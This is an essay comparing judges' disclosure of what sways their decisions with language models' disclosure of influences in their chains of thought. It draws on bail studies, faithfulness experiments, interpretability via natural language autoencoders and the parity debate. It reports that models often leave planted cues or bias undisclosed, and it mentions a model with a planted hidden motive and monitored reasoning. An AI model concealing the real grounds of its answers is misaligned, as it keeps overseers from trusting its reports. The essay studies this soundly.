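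On average, this kind of rule reproduced 74% of the 27 decisions that Dhami used to fit it. A weighted sum of all nine factors did just as well. On seven further cases, the simple rule predicted 66% of decisions and the weighted sum 59%, while a coin toss would have predicted about half. Dhami also repeated seven cases, and only 29 of the 81 magistrates decided all seven consistently, so no rule could have predicted the others perfectly.

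The simple rule is therefore a plausible but unproven description of how magistrates decide. In the thesis, Dhami describes a later study of doctors' decisions to prescribe a drug. A rule of the same kind and a regression each reproduced about 74% of those decisions, although the rule used fewer factors. When two formulas fit equally well, the decisions alone can't show which factors the decision-maker used.

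### What the magistrates said they used

After deciding the cases, the magistrates ranked the nine factors by importance. Their rankings barely matched the order of the factors in the fitted rules. The average rank correlation was 0.09, which means the two rankings agreed on which factor was more important in about 20 of the 36 pairs of factors, compared with 18 expected by chance.

That figure understates how accurately the magistrates reported their factors. If a magistrate used only one factor, the order of the other eight in the fitted rule means very little, so even an accurate report could correlate weakly with the rule. A fairer test is whether the magistrates who seemed to use one factor ranked it first. Only 13 of the 61 did, and random ranking would have produced about seven.

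Magistrates ranked the factors named in the Bail Act 1976, such as the offence and previous convictions, higher than those factors placed in the fitted rules. They ranked the other factors lower, including the defendant's sex, which appeared in the rules of 17% of magistrates. Race appeared in the rules of only five magistrates, four of whom were harsher towards white defendants.

Unlike the magistrates, most of the people choosing homes could name the single attribute they had used. One possible reason for the difference is that the magistrates knew what the law expected them to say. While Dhami was designing the study, the chairman of a bench wrote to complain about the inclusion of race, and Dhami suspects that some magistrates deliberately avoided using it. Dhami distinguishes what magistrates state publicly about their decisions from what they privately believe. The ranking task measured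 only the former, so a magistrate who knew that she was softer on women might well have ranked sex last.

Dhami may also have misidentified the factors that some magistrates used. Morris and colleagues found in simulations that they needed about 100 choices per person to measure nine weights and the method accurately, and Dhami had 27. If the fitted rule includes the wrong factor, a magistrate's accurate report will look false. This could explain many of the individual mismatches, but random fitting errors alone would not make magistrates favour the factors named in the Act.

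For the second study, Dhami and another observer recorded about 340 real bail decisions in two courts, one in London and one in a suburb outside it. In each court, a rule with three factors reproduced about 95% of the decisions used to fit it.

| | Suburban court | London court |
|---|---|---|
| Factors in the fitted rule | Prosecution's request, previous court's decision, police decision | Previous conviction for a similar offence, police decision, previous court's decision |
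| Magistrates who named the prosecution's request as important | 2 | not in the rule |
| Magistrates who named the previous court's decision | 2 | 0 |
| Magistrates who named the police decision | 0 | 0 |

The last three rows are based on a questionnaire that about half the magistrates in each court answered. Nine in the London court named previous convictions, the only factor in either rule that the Bail Act mentions explicitly.

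In the real cases, however, the police decision was correlated with the prosecution's request and the defendant's record, so the rule may attribute to the police decision influence that the record actually had. If so, the magistrates who named the record and not the police would have been right. The invented cases avoided this problem but were less realistic.

Whether all these factors are extralegal is also debatable. The Act lets magistrates consider anything that appears relevant, which could include the views of the police and the prosecution. Following those views is less clearly improper than treating women more leniently. But magistrates are supposed to make up their own minds, and a defendant can hardly challenge their reliance on the police if the magistrates don't mention it.

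The magistrates' spoken reasons would not have helped him much either. The magistrates gave reasons in open court in only 20% of cases in the suburban court and 13% in the London court, and these were mostly the standard ones printed on the bail form. A disclosure rate based on such reasons would be very low for almost any factor, proper or improper, whereas the questionnaire at least asked the magistrates what mattered to them.

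### Decision trees for magistrates in Texas

Dhami and Belton (2017), in *On getting inside the judge's mind*, consider two possible objections to research of this kind. One is that researchers often don't study judges deciding real cases. The other is that they pool the decisions of many judges or use formulas that nobody could plausibly follow in their head. A recent study from Texas avoids both problems but lacks the self-reports that Dhami collected.

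Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, which includes Houston, in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*. The magistrates decided whether to release a defendant on a personal bond or require a secured bond, which usually means he must find money to get out. For each magistrate, the researchers fitted a decision tree, a series of up to five questions that ends in a prediction. The first question might be whether the defendant is under 25, and the next whether he has missed court before.

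For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the tree correctly predicted at least 85% of the decisions. But the researchers had first removed the cases that none of the good trees they found for that magistrate could predict, about 18% of all cases. A tree that predicts 85% of the remaining decisions and none of the removed ones is right in only about 70% of the total. The magistrates also refused a personal bond in 82.5% of all the cases, so always predicting refusal would often be right. Some of the trees do better than that rule. The one for Judge 4, for example, was about 93% accurate even when grants and refusals counted equally.

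To justify removing the cases, Manchanda and colleagues read the forms for 100 of them. Magistrates had written their reasons on these forms. The researchers attributed every case to errors on the form, charges in other counties, or details missing from the data. In one case, the defendant had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere. In another, a magistrate refused a personal bond because an assault had been especially violent.

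These explanations are plausible, and they suggest that the written reasons often include something that affected the decision. But the researchers had also listed a magistrate's personal bias as a possible cause of unpredictable decisions, and reading the reasons is a poor way to rule it out, because a magistrate who disliked a defendant would probably have written about the violence of the assault too.

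The trees also differed from one magistrate to another. The defendant's age was important for all 21 magistrates, but whether the defendant was African American was among the 15 most important variables for only 12. In cases the researchers matched as similar, a magistrate reached the same result as in her own earlier case 76% of the time, while two different magistrates agreed about 55% of the time. Like Dhami's courtroom study, these results can't show that race itself changed a decision, because race may be correlated with something the records leave out.

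The study has no self-reports, so it describes how the magistrates decided but not how they say they decided. Asking all 21 magistrates to weight the factors in their trees would show whether their accounts differ as much as their decisions do. Researchers could also count how often the magistrates for whom age or race seemed important mentioned either in the written reasons on their forms.

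## Whether the two gaps can be put on one scale

Counting the mentions on the Texas bail forms would provide data that most studies of judges lack. Those studies measure influence but not disclosure, while many studies of language models measure both. The table compares the main results. "Net" marks a difference between average outcomes, which gives only a minimum for the influence rate.

| Decider | Factor | Influence rate | Disclosure rate | Design |
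|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spamann and Klöhn's 32 US judges | Defendant's character | 45 points, net | No mention by any swayed judge | Between-group |
| Spamann and colleagues' 299 judges in seven countries | Defendant's character | 9 points, net | No figure | Between-group |
| Liu and colleagues' 48 Chinese judges | A strong precedent | 44 points, net | 29% of all judges mentioned their precedent | Between-group |
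| Meier and colleagues' Israeli parole judges | Eighth place in the queue instead of first | About 10 points, net | No figure | Court records |
| Young's 12 open-weight models | Five planted cues | About 34% | 70% | Paired |
| Arcuschin and colleagues' Claude Sonnet 4 | Loan applicant's religion | 3.7 points, net | 12% | Paired |
| Posner and Saran's GPT-5 | Sympathy for a party | 0% | Undefined | Same model, every version |

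The disclosure figures need converting before they can be compared. Young's 70% and Claude's 12% are shares of the decisions that changed with the factor. The Chinese judges' 29% is a share of all 48 judges, whether or not the precedent swayed them. Converting the judges' figures requires assuming that no judge moved against the trend, for example by upholding Horvat's conviction because he seemed likeable.

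### What the judges' silence allows

A 45-point gap among 32 judges implies that the defendant's character swayed about 14 of them. These judges would reverse Horvat's conviction but uphold Vuković's, and roughly half of them decided each case. The one judge who mentioned Horvat's remorse dismissed it and upheld his conviction. Assuming the defendant's character swayed no judge in the opposite direction, that judge would also have upheld Vuković's conviction and so was not among the 14. Therefore, none of the 14 mentioned the defendant's character.

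The disclosure rate in this experiment was zero, but 14 silent judges don't prove that judges like them never disclose such an influence. If the true disclosure rate is d, the chance that n swayed judges all stay silent is (1 − d)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest rate that still fits the result reasonably well:

highest plausible disclosure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 14 judges, this is 19%. If only the seven or so who heard one of the defendants count as swayed, it rises to 35%. This count would be right if, for instance, judges would have treated a defendant with no particular history exactly as they treated Vuković, so that only Horvat's good character affected their decisions.

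Both limits also depend on the size of the gap, which is uncertain.

| Estimate of the influence | Judges swayed | Highest plausible disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 45 points, counting both defendants' judges | 14 | 19% |
| 45 points, counting one defendant's judges | 7 | 35% |
| 33 points, after correcting or leaving out the doubtful entries | 10 | 26% |
| 9 points, as in the seven-country sample | 3 | 63% |

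If the seven-country estimate is also more accurate for American judges, the defendant swayed only about three of the 32, and the silence of three judges is weak evidence.

The Chinese experiment allows an even wider range of disclosure rates. Of the judges who received the strong precedent, 60% reversed the conviction, compared with 16% of the other 38. The precedent therefore swayed about 44% of the judges who received it. If judges mentioned their precedent equally often whichever one they received, about 29% of those who received the strong precedent mentioned it. The disclosure rate is 66% if all the judges who mentioned it were swayed by it, and zero if none were.

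The best guess is about 29%. The precedent had about as strong an effect on the judges who didn't mention it as on the whole sample, which suggests that swayed judges mentioned it about as often as other judges. But only ten judges received the strong precedent, so the guess depends on how three or four people behaved.

### Judges' ranges and models' rates

On planted cues, eight of Young's models had disclosure rates between 40% and 81%. All eight are above the 19% and 35% limits for the American judges, but most are not above the 63% limit. Other results for models fall inside the judges' range. Chen and colleagues found a disclosure rate of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude Sonnet 4 cited religion in 12% of the loan decisions that changed with it. The Chinese judges' range of zero to 66% covers most of the rates reported for models.

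The amount of hidden influence depends even more on which estimate one uses. If the 45-point estimate is right, the defendant's character decided about 45 cases in 100 for the American judges without their disclosing it. Planted cues decided about 10 in 100 for Young's models without being disclosed. With the seven-country estimate, the judges' figure falls to about 9, even if none of them disclosed anything. That is slightly below the models' figure, but the difference is too small to mean much.

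The numbers therefore support the narrow claim that several reasoning models disclose planted cues in their chains of thought more often than the American judges disclosed the influence of a defendant's character in their opinions. The two cases also differ in several ways besides who made the decision.

### What a decider could notice

A model can disclose a planted cue by repeating it, but a judge's hunger isn't in the case file for her to repeat. Horvat's remorse falls between the two. The judge reads about it in the file, but she has to notice how it affects her view of the law, because the file doesn't describe that effect.

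*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an experiment in which Johansson and colleagues (2005) asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the one they had rejected. Many didn't notice, and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. The researchers later found few systematic differences in wording between these explanations and the ones for real choices. In a related experiment by Rebouillat and colleagues (2021), false feedback misled people more when their own evidence for the choice was weak. Judges are in a similar position in finely balanced cases, which are also the cases that sympathy can most easily decide.

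Planted cues are also easier to notice because most of them favour a wrong answer, which conflicts with the model's own working. A likeable defendant in a hard case creates no such conflict, because there are respectable legal arguments for either result. His likeability is more like a cue that favours the right answer, and models disclosed those cues less often in the 2026 replication. A fair comparison with judges would start from those lower disclosure rates.

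### What a decider may admit, and at what cost

According to Liu and colleagues, China's Supreme People's Court issued a notice in 2016 on what the reasoning in a civil judgment should cite. The notice lists statutes, regulations, judicial interpretations and Guiding Cases, and even allows judges to discuss the spirit of some internal guidance documents, but it doesn't list ordinary earlier decisions. French courts are allowed to cite earlier decisions, but by convention they rarely do.

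An American judge who wrote that she had freed Horvat because she admired him would be admitting an error of law, even though no court has a rule against admitting sympathy. In a real case, the prosecution could use that admission on appeal. The judges in the experiment faced no appeal, but they had spent their careers writing opinions for readers who would object to such a statement.

A model faces no comparable penalty for mentioning a cue, though training may have made it avoid some kinds of remark. Mehta's models mentioned hints about as often whether or not the prompt included a statement that someone was monitoring their reasoning. A judge may stay silent about a cue out of prudence or ignorance, but prudence is a less plausible explanation for a model's silence. Equal disclosure rates would not show that judges and models can identify what sways them equally well.

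### Private working and public justification

The American judges wrote short opinions, while Young's 70% comes from chains of thought. In final answers, which are more comparable to opinions, his keyword count found an acknowledgment only 28.6% of the time, which is within the range consistent with the judges' silence. Much of the models' apparent advantage may therefore come from comparing opinions with chains of thought instead of final answers.

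One could also match the texts by recording a judge's private reasoning, using the psychologists' method of asking people to think aloud. Ericsson and Simon, as summarised by Šekrst and Geld, distinguished between saying what is already on one's mind during a task and explaining why one reached a result. Explaining requires further inference, which can go wrong.

Thinking aloud also seems to disturb the task very little. Fox and colleagues (2011) combined 94 studies and found no detectable average effect on accuracy when people only voiced their thoughts, though instructions to describe or explain their thinking did change performance. A recording of a judge thinking aloud would be a closer counterpart to a chain of thought than anything a court publishes. It would still differ in one respect, because developers have trained models to write chains of thought that lead to good answers, and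 judges have had no comparable training in thinking aloud.

### Which model and which judges

No single figure represents language models in general. The American judges would look only somewhat worse than Seed-1.6-Flash, at 40%, but far worse than OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, at 81%. The newest models are hard to measure because several companies release only a summary of the chain of thought.

Judges vary too, as the American and Chinese judges' different treatment of precedent shows.

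### Reading a model's internal states

Researchers obtained every rate in the table by changing a factor, or comparing cases in which it differed, and seeing whether the decision differed too. With a model, they can also record its internal activity. If they could read the actual grounds from that activity, they would have a better standard of truth than behaviour provides, at least for models.

The most direct attempt is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2026. It works on activations, the lists of numbers that represent a model's state at one stage of its computation. One adapted copy of the model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a few short English phrases. A second copy, the reconstructor, sees only those phrases and tries to rebuild the original numbers. Training rewards the verbalizer for phrases that let the reconstructor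 come close. The score is the share of variation recovered:

score = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction ÷ average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the mean scores 0. The versions built for three Claude models scored between about 0.6 and 0.8.

Šekrst and Geld argue that this score measures whether a description identifies an activation, not whether the description is true. Suppose a model is deciding the war crimes appeal and the verbalizer writes: "defendant's remorse, reconciliation work; leaning towards acquittal because of it". The first half may be enough to reconstruct the activation. The second half could be false and the score would hardly change, provided its wording still led to roughly the same activation. Any model that has read the file will have some internal trace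 of Horvat's remorse, even if it gives the remorse no weight.

The evidence so far fits their argument. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from the descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, but deleting a false claim on a related subject did more damage than deleting an unrelated false claim. The reconstructor was therefore making some use of false claims that were close to the truth. All the deleted claims were about the text the model had read, not what the model was doing with it, which someone looking for its actual grounds would want to know. The rate of invented details also stayed flat during training.

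Šekrst and Geld prefer a test in which researchers change the model's internal state and observe the output. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and found an internal feature that seemed to stand for Texas. When they replaced it with one for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. If the feature had meant something else, the answer would probably not have changed that way.

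Researchers can use natural language autoencoders in tests of this kind. When a description indicated that Claude planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit", the researchers changed the word to "mouse" in the description, worked out the corresponding change in the numbers, and applied it to the model. The line then ended in "mouse" about half the time. The change in the output is again the convincing evidence, for the same reason as when Spamann and Klöhn replaced Horvat with Vuković.

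Internal states therefore provide good hypotheses about actual grounds but no independent standard for checking them. In one test, an automated auditor with access to descriptions of a model's internal states identified a hidden motive that researchers had planted in the model, without seeing the training data. Such a tool could also shorten the search for unplanted biases, where the researcher first has to guess which factor to vary. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for recurring themes and confirming those themes by other methods.

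The method has no counterpart for judges, so it can't provide a common scale. It might show that a model had registered a fact its chain of thought left out, but this wouldn't show that the model had also registered the fact's influence on its decision.

### An experiment that would compare like with like

A fair test would give judges and models the same case and treat their decisions and texts in the same way. It might run as follows:

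1. The researchers write a new appeal on an open legal question and keep it offline until everybody has decided it. They prepare three versions, in which the defendant is remorseful, defiant, or not described. Nothing else differs, so any effect comes from remorse alone.
2. Each judge decides one version. Each model decides all three many times, starting afresh each time.
3. Everybody writes an opinion for the parties. Some of the judges also think aloud while they work, and the researchers keep the full chain of thought from each model.
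4. Half of each group decides before writing and half writes before deciding, because Liu's experiments suggest that the order affects how far bias influences a judge.
5. People who don't know which texts came from judges code them all by one set of rules. They record whether a text omits the remorse, recites it, relies on it, or denies that it matters.
6. Finally, the researchers ask every decider directly how much the remorse counted.

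Researchers could then compare the judges' opinions with the models' opinions, and the judges' spoken thoughts with the models' chains of thought. The last step would help to distinguish not knowing the actual grounds for a decision from not disclosing them, at least for judges who answer honestly in private.

Researchers could also use the models' results to check the arithmetic for judges. Since each model decides every version, they would know which versions changed its decision and how often. They could then keep only one version per run, as if each run were a different judge, and calculate the disclosure range from those results. If the true rate often fell outside the range, the assumption that nobody moves against the trend would be unsafe, at least for models.

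The obstacle is recruiting enough judges. If none of the swayed judges mentions the remorse, a study needs 59 of them to bring the highest plausible disclosure rate down to 5%. Finding 59 swayed judges requires about 130 judges with a 45-point effect and about 650 with a 9-point effect. The larger number is more than twice as many as Spamann and colleagues recruited in seven countries.

None of the studies in the table meets all these conditions. Posner and Saran came close by giving GPT-4o the same appeal as the American judges, but the defendants differed in several traits, and the published description doesn't include a count of how often the model mentioned those traits. Katz and Zamir gave people and models the same cases and examined the models' reasoning. However, their cases set the law against fairness, and a judge may sometimes properly consider fairness.

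### The parity argument

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) developed the parity argument in response to demands for full explanations from AI systems. A UK House of Lords committee, for example, had called it unacceptable to deploy a system that substantially affects someone's life unless it could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions.

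Zerilli and colleagues replied that nobody asks this of people. We explain why Mary stayed home on Saturday by saying she is saving for a house, and we don't ask about her neurons. Judges give the same everyday kind of reasons, which may conceal motives they are barely aware of. A machine should therefore have to give reasons at that level too, such as how heavily it weighed each factor.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out the argument in three lines, which run roughly like this:

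1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If they are, it is a mistake to demand that they be more transparent.
3. It is therefore a mistake to demand that they be more transparent.

Measurements are relevant to Zerilli and colleagues' claim that AI systems are at least as transparent as people. They based the claim on research into anchoring, prejudice and other influences on human judgment, and on the fact that appeal courts seldom overturn a trial judge's view of a witness's credibility. This evidence shows that people are open to hidden influences, but not how often they disclose what influenced them. For AI systems, they had in mind explanations such as a list of the factors that raised or lowered a driver's insurance premium. The claim predates language models that reason their way to an answer in ordinary prose.

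The later evidence gives their claim some support. Reasoning models seem to disclose planted cues in their chains of thought at least as often as judges disclose sympathy in their opinions. In their final answers, the models may disclose cues about as often as judges disclose sympathy. There is too little evidence to rank models and judges on biases that nobody planted. The claim is also about AI systems in general, and it could easily be true of one model and false of another.

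Measurement can't settle whether it would be a mistake to demand more transparency from models that are already as transparent as judges, because that question is about what people are owed. If judges and models both disclosed 20% of improper influences, one could conclude that 20% is good enough for models, or that it is a scandal in both cases. Zerilli and colleagues think the standard should depend on the stakes of a decision, not on who makes it. Their one exception is that a stricter standard for machines would probably be justified if machines became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

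### Replies to the demand for equal standards

Zerilli and colleagues accept that there is a reason to make any decision as transparent as one reasonably can. Critics use this against them, arguing that a machine's design is easier to inspect than a brain, so more transparency is feasible for machines and people may ask for more. The critics add that people design machines and can redesign them, so people are more responsible for what a machine decides than for what another person decides.

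Their example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, which killed 189 people. In everyday terms, the aircraft's stability system "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down. That explanation is accurate but of little use to an engineer, who needs to know that the design relied heavily on a single sensor, which was faulty.

The paired design strengthens this reply. A court that used a model could rerun each defendant's file with his religion changed and see whether the sentence changed, which isn't possible with a judge. Even if models' written reasons were no more candid than judges' opinions, a losing party could learn more about why the model ruled against him, and it seems reasonable to let him.

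Hill accepts for the sake of argument that machines are as transparent as people. He objects that what remains hidden in people is fairly stable, much the same from person to person, and safe, while what remains hidden in AI systems is none of these. People will go on being prejudiced in familiar ways, but a machine may develop new forms of prejudice and new ways of concealing them.

Researchers can check part of this objection. Models vary a great deal, as their disclosure rates show. But judges are less uniform than Hill suggests, since two magistrates in Harris County reached the same result in similar cases only about 55% of the time. His worry about safety is harder to test, because it concerns rare and extreme decisions that a few thousand bail cases or exam questions are unlikely to include.

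The science writer Emma Young (2022) reports that Bonezzi and colleagues attribute the higher standard people set for machines to a mistaken belief that we understand how other people decide. Even if they are right, the higher standard could still be sensible, for example because a model is easier to test than a person.

### Two recent positions

Simon (2026), in *Can We Trust Humans with Legal Reasoning?*, criticizes judges more harshly than Zerilli and colleagues do. Simon holds that the predominant kind of American judicial reasoning violates the norms of principled legal reasoning. The violations, Simon argues, are by-products of the mental processes that let people make complex decisions at all. Judicial opinions are also ideal training material for AI, so developers must choose whether machines should imitate judges or leave out their foibles. Machines without those foibles might be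 more faithful to the law than judges are.

That possibility concerns the decisions more than the reasons. A machine that applied the law perfectly would have no improper influence to disclose, just as GPT-5 had no influence from sympathy to disclose in the accident case. But if a machine applied the law imperfectly and had learned to write from judicial opinions, it might also have learned to leave out what judges leave out.

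In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, Cox (2026) finds a gap between stated and actual grounds even in judges who are honest, unbiased and fully aware of their reasons. Cox's example is a judge who doesn't know what the law requires of him. A driverless car is heading for a busy intersection where a van full of students has broken down. Turner, a bystander, hacks into the car and makes it swerve. This saves the students, but the car hits a cyclist called Primo, who sues.

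On one theory of the law, Primo should win because Turner used him merely as a means of saving others. On the conventional theory, Turner should win because public necessity is a complete defence. The judge thinks each theory is equally likely to be right. Whichever way he rules, his opinion will argue from one theory, even though his even split between the two was among his actual grounds. Cox argues that admitting this would almost certainly defeat the judge's purpose. Both theories treat ruling for the wrong reasons as a serious wrong, and neither counts the judge's own doubts as a right reason.

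Experiments with likeable defendants would never detect this gap, because it involves no extralegal factor. A similar gap occurs in models. For example, doubts about a film's release date appeared in some of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains of thought but never in its final answers. In both cases, the public text conveys more certainty than the process behind it.

Cox concludes that wanting an explanation that matches the real reasons does not justify preferring a human judge. This supports the parity argument, but Cox also rejects a common argument for machines, that people are entitled only to the better decision, whoever or whatever makes it. Building a machine usually means fixing its objective in advance, and someone unsure what the law requires doesn't know which objective would be better. The remaining question is whether to settle such doubts in advance with a general rule or case by case.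 A driverless car needs a rule because it has no time to deliberate, but courts may exist partly to decide hard cases one at a time.

Posner also prefers a human judge in the closest cases. In his 2026 lecture, the University of Chicago Law School reports, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." That reason has little to do with how well the written grounds match the actual ones, so he would presumably still prefer a human to a model that disclosed every coin toss.
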